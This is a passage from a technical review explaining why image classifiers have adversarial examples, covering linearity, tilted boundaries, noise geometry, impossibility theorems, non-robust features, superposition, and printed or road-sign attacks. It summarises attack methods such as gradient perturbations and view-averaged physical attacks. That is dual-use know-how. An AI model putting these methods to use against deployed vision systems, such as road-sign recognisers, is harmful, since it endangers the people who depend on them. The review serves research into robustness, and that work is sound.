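Tanay and Griffin object that the sum leaves out the score the perturbation has to overcome. That score is also a sum over n inputs, so it may grow with n as fast as the shift does. To test this, they trained two linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s, one on the original 28×28 digits and one on digits enlarged to 200×200, which have 51 times as many pixels. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 distance needed to make them misread 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image. The change per pixel was therefore about 0.16 in both cases and looked equally large to a person.

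Whether the score grows as fast as the shift depends on how well the weights match the image. With the same 150,528 inputs and a typical pixel value of 0.5, if the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the score is a random sum of about √150,528 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 1.9, and a shift of 5.9 overwhelms it. If all the weights raise the score for the correct class, the score is about 750 and the same shift hardly matters. The linearity argument therefore works only if much of a network's weight has little to do with what makes the image belong to its class.

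Tanay and Griffin also constructed a case where this premise fails. Their images were 100×100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and then a person can't tell which class the image belongs to either. The model therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

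They add that the perturbations for linear digit classifiers differ in kind from the one that made GoogLeNet misclassify the panda. The digit perturbations are easy to see, and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. So the failure of linear models, which Goodfellow and colleagues treat as support for their explanation, does little to explain why deep networks fail after invisible changes.

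### Tilted boundaries

Their own explanation starts from the observation that real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images and hardly vary in some directions. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are always black. A classifier can put a large weight on a corner pixel without changing its answer for any ordinary digit, so the weight doesn't affect its test error. An attacker can exploit that weight by brightening the pixel slightly.

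In the simplest version, a linear classifier scores images by w·x, the weighted sum of their values, and u is a direction of length 1 in which no ordinary image varies, so that u·x = 0. Replacing w with w + ku leaves every ordinary score unchanged, since

(w + ku)·x = w·x.

But the distance from an image to the decision boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector. If w has length 1 and is at right angles to u, an image with a score of 1 is at a distance of 1 when k = 0 and about 0.1 when k = 10. Increasing k further tilts the boundary until it runs almost alongside the data, making the distance as small as desired.

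Tilting the boundary changes few labels even if the images vary slightly along u. Tanay and Griffin calculate that if the variance along u is a millionth of that in the other relevant direction, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classifier's labels for only 0.2% of images.

On this account, a strong penalty on large weights should make a model harder to fool, because it discourages weights that contribute nothing to accuracy. This fits the early MNIST results, in which the linear model with the strongest penalty was the hardest to fool but also the least accurate.

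Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that tilting the boundary can also make a nonlinear network vulnerable. They took a four-layer network that read house numbers with 92.0% accuracy and altered its first layer to respond strongly to 32 directions in which the images barely vary. Its accuracy did not change, but the median L2 perturbation needed to mislead it fell from 1.5 to 0.067. Two equally accurate networks can thus differ more than twentyfold in how easily they are fooled. Because the researchers introduced the tilt deliberately, the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary training produces one. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) offers the related conjecture that training on adversarial examples prevents the boundary from tilting.

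### Errors under random noise

Another line of argument starts from the errors a classifier makes on noisy images, which occur without anyone searching for them. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) ask how close the nearest error should be, given how often these errors occur.

Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.1 and 150,528 values, the noise typically has an L2 length of 0.1 × 388, or about 39. Suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong and that its decision boundary is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1, however many dimensions there are. One per cent of a bell curve lies more than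 2.33 standard deviations above the middle. The boundary must therefore be 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, from the original image. In general, for an error rate μ below one half,

distance to the nearest error = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area below it.

In three dimensions the result would be unremarkable, because the noise would typically have a length of 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. In 150,528 dimensions, the nearest error is nearly 170 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. A classifier that occasionally fails under heavy, visible noise will therefore also fail under a tiny change in the right direction.

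The argument assumes that the noisy copies keep their correct label, that the classifier gets some of them wrong, and that the boundary is nearly flat. The last assumption is the doubtful one for a neural network. Ford and colleagues tested it on networks for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. For each test image, they estimated the noise level that produced 1% errors and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the flat-boundary prediction. For example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" would be at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189.

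Two networks trained on adversarial examples did not fit the prediction. The CIFAR-10 network's nearest errors were somewhat further away than they would be with a flat boundary. The MNIST network resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise, so a flat boundary described it poorly.

For noisy images, unlike clean ones, the flatness assumption is unnecessary. A classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, implies that half of the noisy copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever shape the errors form. A flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as possible for a given error rate. All five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already near this limit.

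This makes large gains in robustness look hard to achieve. For the typical noisy copy to be at a distance of 1 from the nearest error when σ = 0.1, a classifier would have to misclassify fewer than one noisy copy in 10²³. Training on noise falls far short of that. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of up to σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Their argument explains why adversarial examples are so close to the original inputs, but not why networks make mistakes in noise that people don't.

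### Theorems about every classifier

Some researchers have tried to prove that no classifier could avoid adversarial examples. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task with two classes of points, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. But a search confined to the inner sphere found errors an average of 0.18 from its starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

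Their theorem assumes that the points are uniformly distributed on the sphere and that the classifier gets some positive share of them wrong, up to one half. It assumes nothing about the classifier's design. The average distance to the nearest error is then at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√n,

which is about 0.10 for 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives a version with explicit constants, which puts the limit at about 0.19. The reason is that nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Even if the errors are packed together around one pole, a cap that holds 1% of the surface has to extend almost to the equator, so most points are near its edge.

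A classifier can avoid these adversarial examples by making no errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues achieved this with a network that squares its inputs, which suits spheres, and an unlimited supply of training points. With only a million training points, the same network still classified every random test point correctly, but most of its 500 learned coefficients were outside the range required for perfect classification, and it had adversarial examples.

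Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem closer to real images, in which each of n pixel values lies between 0 and 1. They assume that

- the classifier assigns a class to every possible image, with no option to answer "don't know";
- the class in question takes up at most half of the space of possible images;
- the images of that class are not too concentrated, so that their probability density never exceeds some number U, where U = 1 means that they are spread evenly over the whole space.

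A random image of the class is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a different label, with a probability of at least

1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%, regardless of the number of pixels. But U can be enormous. If every value in a 32×32 colour image stays in the darker half of its range and the class is otherwise evenly spread, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, more than ten times the L2 length of an 8/255 shift in every value. Real photographs are far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The theorem is also weak for L∞ budgets, since at ε = 8/255 the formula gives a negative number even when U = 1.

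A classifier may also be right to assign a different label within ε. If the correct label changes there too, even a perfect classifier fits the theorem's description.

Shafahi and colleagues argue that the number of pixels is not the underlying cause. If every MNIST pixel becomes a block of b×b identical pixels, both the image's L2 norm and the L2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grow by a factor of b. Digits enlarged to 56×56 have about as many values as CIFAR-10 images, but networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to mislead, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They say that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the distance used. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any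 classifier*, replace the density condition with the assumption that a smooth function generates the images from random numbers. They too derive limits on the robustness of every classifier, and show that some perturbations transfer between accurate ones.

### Networks with random weights

Other theorems make assumptions about the network instead of the images, namely that its weights are random, as they are before training. The earlier example of a single weighted sum with unrelated weights illustrates the idea. The image had a length of about 194 and a score of about 1.9, and the gradient had a length of about 3.9. The score therefore reaches zero at an L2 distance of about 0.5, which is the length of the image divided by √n.

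Researchers first proved that perturbations of roughly this relative size suffice for random networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The early proofs applied only to networks whose layers get narrower, but later ones removed this restriction. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extended the result to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, but its proof uses larger perturbations than necessary and gives no method for finding them.

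Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, closed both gaps in February 2026. They prove that, for a given image, a single gradient step changes the label with a probability of at least 95%. Provided that most pixel values are not close to zero, the step is of the order of the image's length divided by √n, essentially the smallest distance possible. They assume that

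- the weights are independent draws from a bell curve, on the scale commonly used to start training;
- the number of layers stays fixed as the image grows, and the image is large enough;
- the layers are not too narrow and do not widen too much from one to the next;
- each unit applies a smooth function, which excludes the common step of replacing negative values with zero;
- the network chooses between two classes by the sign of a single score, and no input value exceeds 1 in size.

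The proof gives the linearity argument a rigorous form. With high probability, the score is no larger than some constant a, the gradient has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that far against a positive score lowers it by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3,

which is more than a, so the sign flips. Goodfellow and colleagues had to assume that a network is nearly linear over such a short distance, whereas Daniely and Mehalel prove it for random weights.

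"Most" in their title refers to random draws of the weights, not to networks in use. An untrained network has not learned any correct answers that a small change to the input could reverse, and training moves the weights away from their random starting values. According to the 2025 paper, other researchers have proved that adversarial examples exist in some trained two-layer networks.

### Why some classifiers resist

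These changes don't mislead people, who see the same images with just as many pixels. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a person's. Experiments on networks provide stronger evidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on adversarial examples, its error rate on digits altered by the fast gradient method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the images still had 784 pixels and the network was still made of nearly linear units.

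High dimension therefore cannot be enough on its own to produce adversarial examples. The linearity argument requires much of a network's weight to have little to do with the class of the image, and this premise fails. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that a network with a hidden layer can represent a function that resists small changes, but they attribute the vulnerability to ordinary training, which doesn't search for such a function. Ford and colleagues assume that a classifier makes errors on noisy images often enough for an error to lie near the original image, which isn't true of a classifier that resists visible noise. The theorem on random networks doesn't apply to people or trained networks, since their connections are no longer random.

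If a classifier beats the limits in the inevitability theorems on real images, those images don't meet the theorems' conditions, most likely because they are too concentrated. Gilmer and colleagues estimated how far away a classifier's errors could be on MNIST. For a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average L2 distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3. They then constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and was 6.59 away on average, by placing the errors beyond a flat boundary along the direction in which the digits vary most. The geometry of the digits therefore allows errors to be that far away, although no known classifier makes its mistakes there.

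## Explanations from the features that networks learn

The linearity argument requires that a network put much of its weight on patterns that have little to do with what people see as the object. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks do this because many of these patterns predict the label, in new images as well as in the training set, even though people can't make sense of them. Training usually rewards accuracy alone, so a faint texture that goes with the label "dog" can be as useful as a tail. An attacker can then reverse the texture without visibly changing the dog.

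### Useful features that a small change can reverse

For a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, which means it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst perturbation within the budget for each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

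The framework is loosely based on a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). In the model, one strong feature equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = 3/√d.

With d = 3,072, η is about 0.054, so the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η, or about 0.11, against the label, the mean changes from ηy to −ηy and the sign of the average matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. With p = 0.95, a classifier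 that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Small shifts add up here just as they do in the linearity argument, but the weak features carry real information, and a classifier that ignores them loses accuracy. In this model, no classifier can escape the trade-off. After the attack, an input of class +1 has weak features that look exactly like those of class −1. If its strong feature is correct, it is indistinguishable from an ordinary input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Suppose the classifier answers "+1" to such inputs with probability q. That adds pq to its accuracy under attack and (1 − p)q to its ordinary error rate. Inputs with the opposite strong feature offer worse terms, so

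accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × ordinary error rate.

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to a mismatch between two definitions of distance. Suppose one measurement averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.1 or −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The fainter measurement predicts the class better because its averages lie two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the other. The best classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the faint one a weight of 40 and the other a weight of 1, and it is right 98.7% of the time. A perturbation with an L2 length of 0.2 is small by the attacker's measure but equals four standard deviations of the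 faint measurement, and it can cut accuracy to about 9%. Ilyas and colleagues prove for a model of this kind that training against such attacks has the same effect as assuming more variance in the faint measurement, which reduces its weight.

They add that robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy. For some distributions, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though ordinary training produces one that is accurate but not robust.

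### Training without the non-robust features

No one can list the features in a set of photographs and delete the brittle ones. Ilyas and colleagues instead used a network that already resisted small perturbations to choose which features to keep:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 by adversarial training, that is, on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns.
2. For each training image x, take another training image at random and alter it by gradient descent until the robust network's last hidden layer responds to it much as it responds to x.
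3. Give the altered image the label of x.
4. Train a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way, and test it on ordinary images.

Because the starting image is random, any remaining trace of it should be unrelated to the label. As a control, the researchers made another set of images the same way, but with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. The budgets limit L2 distance, and a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the image amounts to about 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels.

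| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Images matched to the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Images matched to the ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the images matched to the robust network produced a fairly robust network, so ordinary training doesn't produce a fragile network on every dataset. Attacking the new network with up to 2,500 steps of projected gradient descent, or with a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, did not push its accuracy at ε = 0.25 much lower. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the robust one, so the images probably didn't just encode the robust network's weights.

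Much of the robustness did not carry over to the new network, however. At ε = 0.25, it correctly classified 77.33% of its own training images, 62.49% of unseen images altered in the same way, and only 48.27% of ordinary test images. Images in the control set tend to look like the random starting picture rather than the one that supplied the label, so most labels would seem wrong to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.68% of ordinary images correctly.

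### Training on the wrong labels

The other experiment tests whether the perturbations themselves carry information about real images:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong label for each training image, either at random or by moving one place along the list of classes, so that every cat becomes a "deer".
3. Perturb the image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, until the network gives it the new label.
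4. Train a new network on the perturbed images with their new labels.
5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the training set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, except where the random choice happens to pick the correct one. The researchers repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine groups of animal classes, with a budget of 3. The table gives the percentage of ordinary test images that the new networks classified correctly.

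| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, labels moved one place | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because guessing would score 10%. In the other collection, dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes, so always answering "dog" would score about 58%.

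When every label moves one place, a network that learns from what people can see should label a cat "deer". On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the moved label only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Small perturbations hardly change what a robust network recognises, so the new network had little to learn from except the visible objects.

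The result rules out the idea that standard attacks exploit only meaningless quirks of one network. If the original network had put a large weight on a pattern that predicts nothing in real images, the new network would have learned that pattern too and failed on the test images. The result is also evidence against boundary tilting as a complete explanation, since a direction in which real images hardly vary can't help classify them. But an experiment with one kind of attack can't show that every adversarial example depends on useful features.

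Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar features of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that did better on the ordinary test set were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50.

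### Where the accuracy might come from

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, proposed that the relabelled images could also teach correct labels through faint traces of robust features in the perturbations. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the images labelled "cat" are half cats and half dogs, so the feature averages zero. The attack then pushes each image towards its new label, which raises the average to 0.1 for "cat" and lowers it to −0.1 for "dog". A network can learn from that difference. Goh estimated that such leakage explains at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy obtained with random labels.

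Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that this can happen and point to the other version of the experiment. If all cats become "dogs" and all dogs become "cats", the robust feature has a value of about −0.9 in every image labelled "cat", so relying on it gives the wrong answer. Any accuracy on the real test set must then come from something other than that feature. The reply is convincing for the 43.7%, but the higher figure of 63.3% remains a poor measure of what non-robust features can do alone.

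Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was copying the old one, which is called distillation. He showed that networks can also learn from images that carry another model's mistaken labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they also propose that the new network copies features, but that copying useless features would not have produced accuracy on real images. For example, a moderately accurate network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green with frogs. A network trained on that label would learn the same association, which is partly correct.

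The formal definition of a non-robust feature is harder to defend than the experimental evidence. Adding a useless, fragile pattern to a robust feature produces a feature that the definition counts as useful and non-robust, although only its robust part is useful. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because it gives every distribution non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixed features but argue that their experiment excludes them. They say an attack on a mixed feature would reverse only the useless part and leave the robust part attached to the wrong label, so the new network would fail.

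### Adversarial examples that carry no useful features

Nakkiran also built adversarial examples that a new network can't learn from. He trained a ResNet-18 as the target and ten more as a reference group. Each step of his attack lowers

loss(target network, wrong label) + average loss(reference networks, true label),

so the perturbation has to fool the target while the other ten networks still answer correctly. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every label one place. In the table, "new network" means one trained on ordinary images, and "retrained" means one trained on the relabelled adversarial examples. All figures are percentages.

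| Attack | Fools target | Fools new network | Retrained: correct label | Retrained: moved label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, standard | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| L∞, Nakkiran | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| L2, standard | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| L2, Nakkiran | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

His perturbations fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled other networks, even those outside the reference group. Networks trained on the perturbed images learned the moved labels, as a person would have. So the same classifier has both kinds of adversarial examples, and the attack method determines which kind it produces.

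Nakkiran's other example has no brittle features. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier would withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then flip its prediction on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, but became fragile as its decision boundary bent around the mislabelled images.

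Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing overfitting and other faults won't remove the problem as long as some do. They also saw support for their view of transfer, because perturbations without useful features did not carry over to other networks.

They also argue that networks in their experiment followed the non-robust features more than the visible objects. Their figures support this, at 43.7% against 16.2%, and so do Nakkiran's L2 results with the standard attack, by a small margin. With his standard L∞ attack, however, the network agreed with the moved labels more often. The two sets of L2 results aren't directly comparable, because Nakkiran's budget of 2.5 was five times theirs. How strongly a network prefers non-robust features therefore seems to depend on the attack and the budget, though such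 features exist in all these cases.

### What people can see

Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features incomprehensible to humans. Menn, Feng and Lee dispute this in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022). They suspected that a perturbation looks like static because each network adds its own noise to a pattern that people could recognise. To remove the noise, they took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and made ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph for each of 270 networks. They computed a perturbation for every copy and averaged the 2,700 results for each photograph.

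Twelve people looked at the averaged perturbations alone, amplified and with the sign reversed, and chose the best of the 20 labels. Their accuracy was 80.7%, excluding the highest and lowest score in each group, compared with 5% for guessing. The network VGG-16 scored 56% on these perturbations and 5.5% on perturbations from a single network.

The averaged perturbations still cut the accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2% at a size of 0.02 per pixel value, or about five brightness levels. Random noise of the same size had no effect.

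However, people recognised the original object. An untargeted perturbation mostly subtracts the features of the true class, so with its sign reversed it looks like a faint drawing of that object. This doesn't show that anyone could see the wrong class in the perturbation. Targeted attacks give some evidence that people could. Averaged perturbations meant to turn a Siamese cat into a tiger made the fur more orange and the stripes stronger. The method gave no such clear result for dissimilar classes, such as a cat and a car. Menn and colleagues suggest that in these cases the perturbations for different networks add different features, which cancel out in the average. Averaging also keeps only what 270 networks have in common, so it would remove quirks of the kind Nakkiran found.

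Menn and colleagues explain the relabelling experiment by saying that the new network learned recognisable features from the perturbations. Such features can still be non-robust. A stripe, for example, can be recognisable when amplified even if a change too faint to notice is enough to add or remove it.

Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that perturbations at their actual strength can fool people as well as neural networks when viewing time is limited, according to Wiyatno and colleagues. With normal viewing, people resist them. Wiyatno and colleagues compare the effect to optical illusions, which also exploit processes that work well on natural scenes. "Imperceptible" is therefore too strong a word for many of these perturbations, since a change that people may not notice can still influence what they see at a glance.

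### Features that share dimensions

A rival explanation locates the problem in how a network stores features. In many networks, a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity, and the network reads the feature by measuring how far the activity extends in that direction. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can hold more features if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Reading feature j then gives

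aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i,

where a is the strength of a feature and v is its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference from other features. It usually stays small, because most features are absent from any one image.

An attacker can exploit the overlap between features by making many small changes. Suppose that 100 features share 20 dimensions and that each of the other 99 overlaps with a target feature by about 0.2, either positively or negatively. If the attacker changes each of those 99 by only 0.05, always with the sign that raises the target's reading, the reading rises by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1. The network then responds as if the target feature were fully present, although the attacker hasn't changed that feature itself.

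*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks pack in more features when each feature occurs more rarely, so the researchers controlled the overlap by changing how often features occurred. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but fell temporarily when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the overlap, leaving about half as much interference between features on average.

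Gorton and Lewis have only indirect evidence from real networks. They trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, on versions of ResNet-18 with different degrees of adversarial training. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images altered by projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images. But a network that had stopped using non-robust features might also be easier to reconstruct, because there would be fewer features to describe. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

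Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made more exact predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, the input contains evidence for each of several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. To switch the network's answer from one class to another most efficiently, an attacker should change each class's evidence in proportion to how far its direction in that layer points from the first class towards the second. Projected gradient descent found perturbations that closely matched this prediction. Their cosine similarity to the predicted ones (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

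When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

The artificial task also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When classes occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When Stevinson and colleagues made classes occur together in a fixed circular pattern, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

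In vision transformers trained on photographs with a narrow layer before the output, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps between the directions that represent the classes predicted both side effects. When the narrow layer had 2 dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but with 10 dimensions it was only 0.16. Without a narrow layer, a strong penalty on large weights made the network use fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

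The high correlations are less surprising than they look, because in two dimensions an attack that moves an image from "truck" towards "car" has hardly any other way to go, so its effect on the remaining classes is almost fixed. Attacks still succeeded in the network with 10 dimensions, where overlap in the last layer predicted little about them. Interference in earlier layers may be responsible there, but these measurements don't test that. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but do not conclude that it is necessary.

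### How to tell the accounts apart

Each mechanism can produce adversarial examples without the others. In the model by Tsipras and colleagues, a single weighted sum is enough, and no features have to share limited space. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, the data would not make an uncompressed network vulnerable. Nakkiran's black and white images involve neither brittle features nor many classes in a narrow layer. It is still unknown how much each mechanism contributes in an ordinary image classifier.

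Ilyas and colleagues attribute networks' vulnerability to patterns in the data. In the superposition account, the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by reducing the overlap inside a trained classifier while keeping its features the same. If superposition is the main cause, small perturbations should no longer fool the classifier, and its ordinary accuracy should hardly change. If the features themselves are brittle, the classifier should remain just as easy to fool. Nobody yet has a method for doing this in a large network.

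The importance of quirks is easier to measure. For each test image, a researcher could find the smallest standard adversarial perturbation and the smallest one that fools only one network. If the two are about the same size, a network that relied on no brittle features would still be easy to fool. If the quirks need much larger perturbations, removing the brittle features would make the network substantially harder to fool.

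Experiments on people could test whether the features are as foreign to human vision as Ilyas and colleagues suppose. Participants could be briefly shown a picture of a cat, altered so that a network labels it either "deer" or "truck". If they answered "deer" more often for the first version than for the second, that would be evidence that people respond to the features too. A drop in accuracy alone would not be enough, because any disturbance makes an image harder to recognise.

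## Altered road signs and other printed objects

A physical adversarial example is a real object, such as a sticker or a printed sign, that makes a model err when a camera captures it. For example, an attacker who can't edit the images from a passing car's camera can put a sticker on a road sign. The attacker has much less control over the network's input than in the digital experiments, because distance, angle, light and the camera all affect the pixel values.

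### From the printer to the camera

Suppose someone prints the altered four-pixel image, whose pixels are alternately 0.1 darker and 0.1 brighter than the original's. From further away, a camera may record each pair of neighbouring pixels as one, so the changes within each pair cancel out. If the camera still records every pixel but the picture is shifted one pixel to the right, the model multiplies each change by the wrong weight. The changes then raise the score by 0.17 instead of lowering it by 0.22.

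*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists further obstacles. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register a very faint change. Digital attacks also usually alter the entire image, but an attacker can't alter the trees and sky behind a road sign, and that background looks different from every position.

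Many perturbations still work after being printed and photographed under easy conditions. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld phone. They worked in ordinary indoor light and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page. Software used codes printed in the corners to straighten and crop each picture.

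The network correctly classified 36.3% of the files altered with one gradient step and a budget of 16/255, and 36.4% of the photographs of their printouts. It correctly classified 79.8% of the photographs of the printed originals, so printing and photographing alone did little harm. Other attacks survived this process less well. The table gives the destruction rate, the percentage of successful adversarial examples that the network classified correctly after printing and photographing. Each figure comes from a random sample of 102 images.

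| Attack | ε = 16/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 12.5 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 61.1 |
| Repeated small steps | 40.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 71.7 |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 72.2 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 82.1 |

The attacks that work best on digital files are the most likely to fail when printed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values. A second test supports this. It used only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence, which an attacker might expect to survive printing better. With pixel changes of up to 16/255, the destruction rate fell to 5.1% for one-step examples, but rose to 60% for repeated steps and 87.5% for repeated steps toward the least likely label.

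They also applied distortions one at a time to image files. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples made by the first two methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80–90% of those made with repeated steps.

### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, make the distortions part of the search. Instead of looking for an image x′ that fools the network once, they look for one that fools it on average over many simulated views:

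maximise E[log P(t | v(x′)) − λ·d(v(x′), v(x))].

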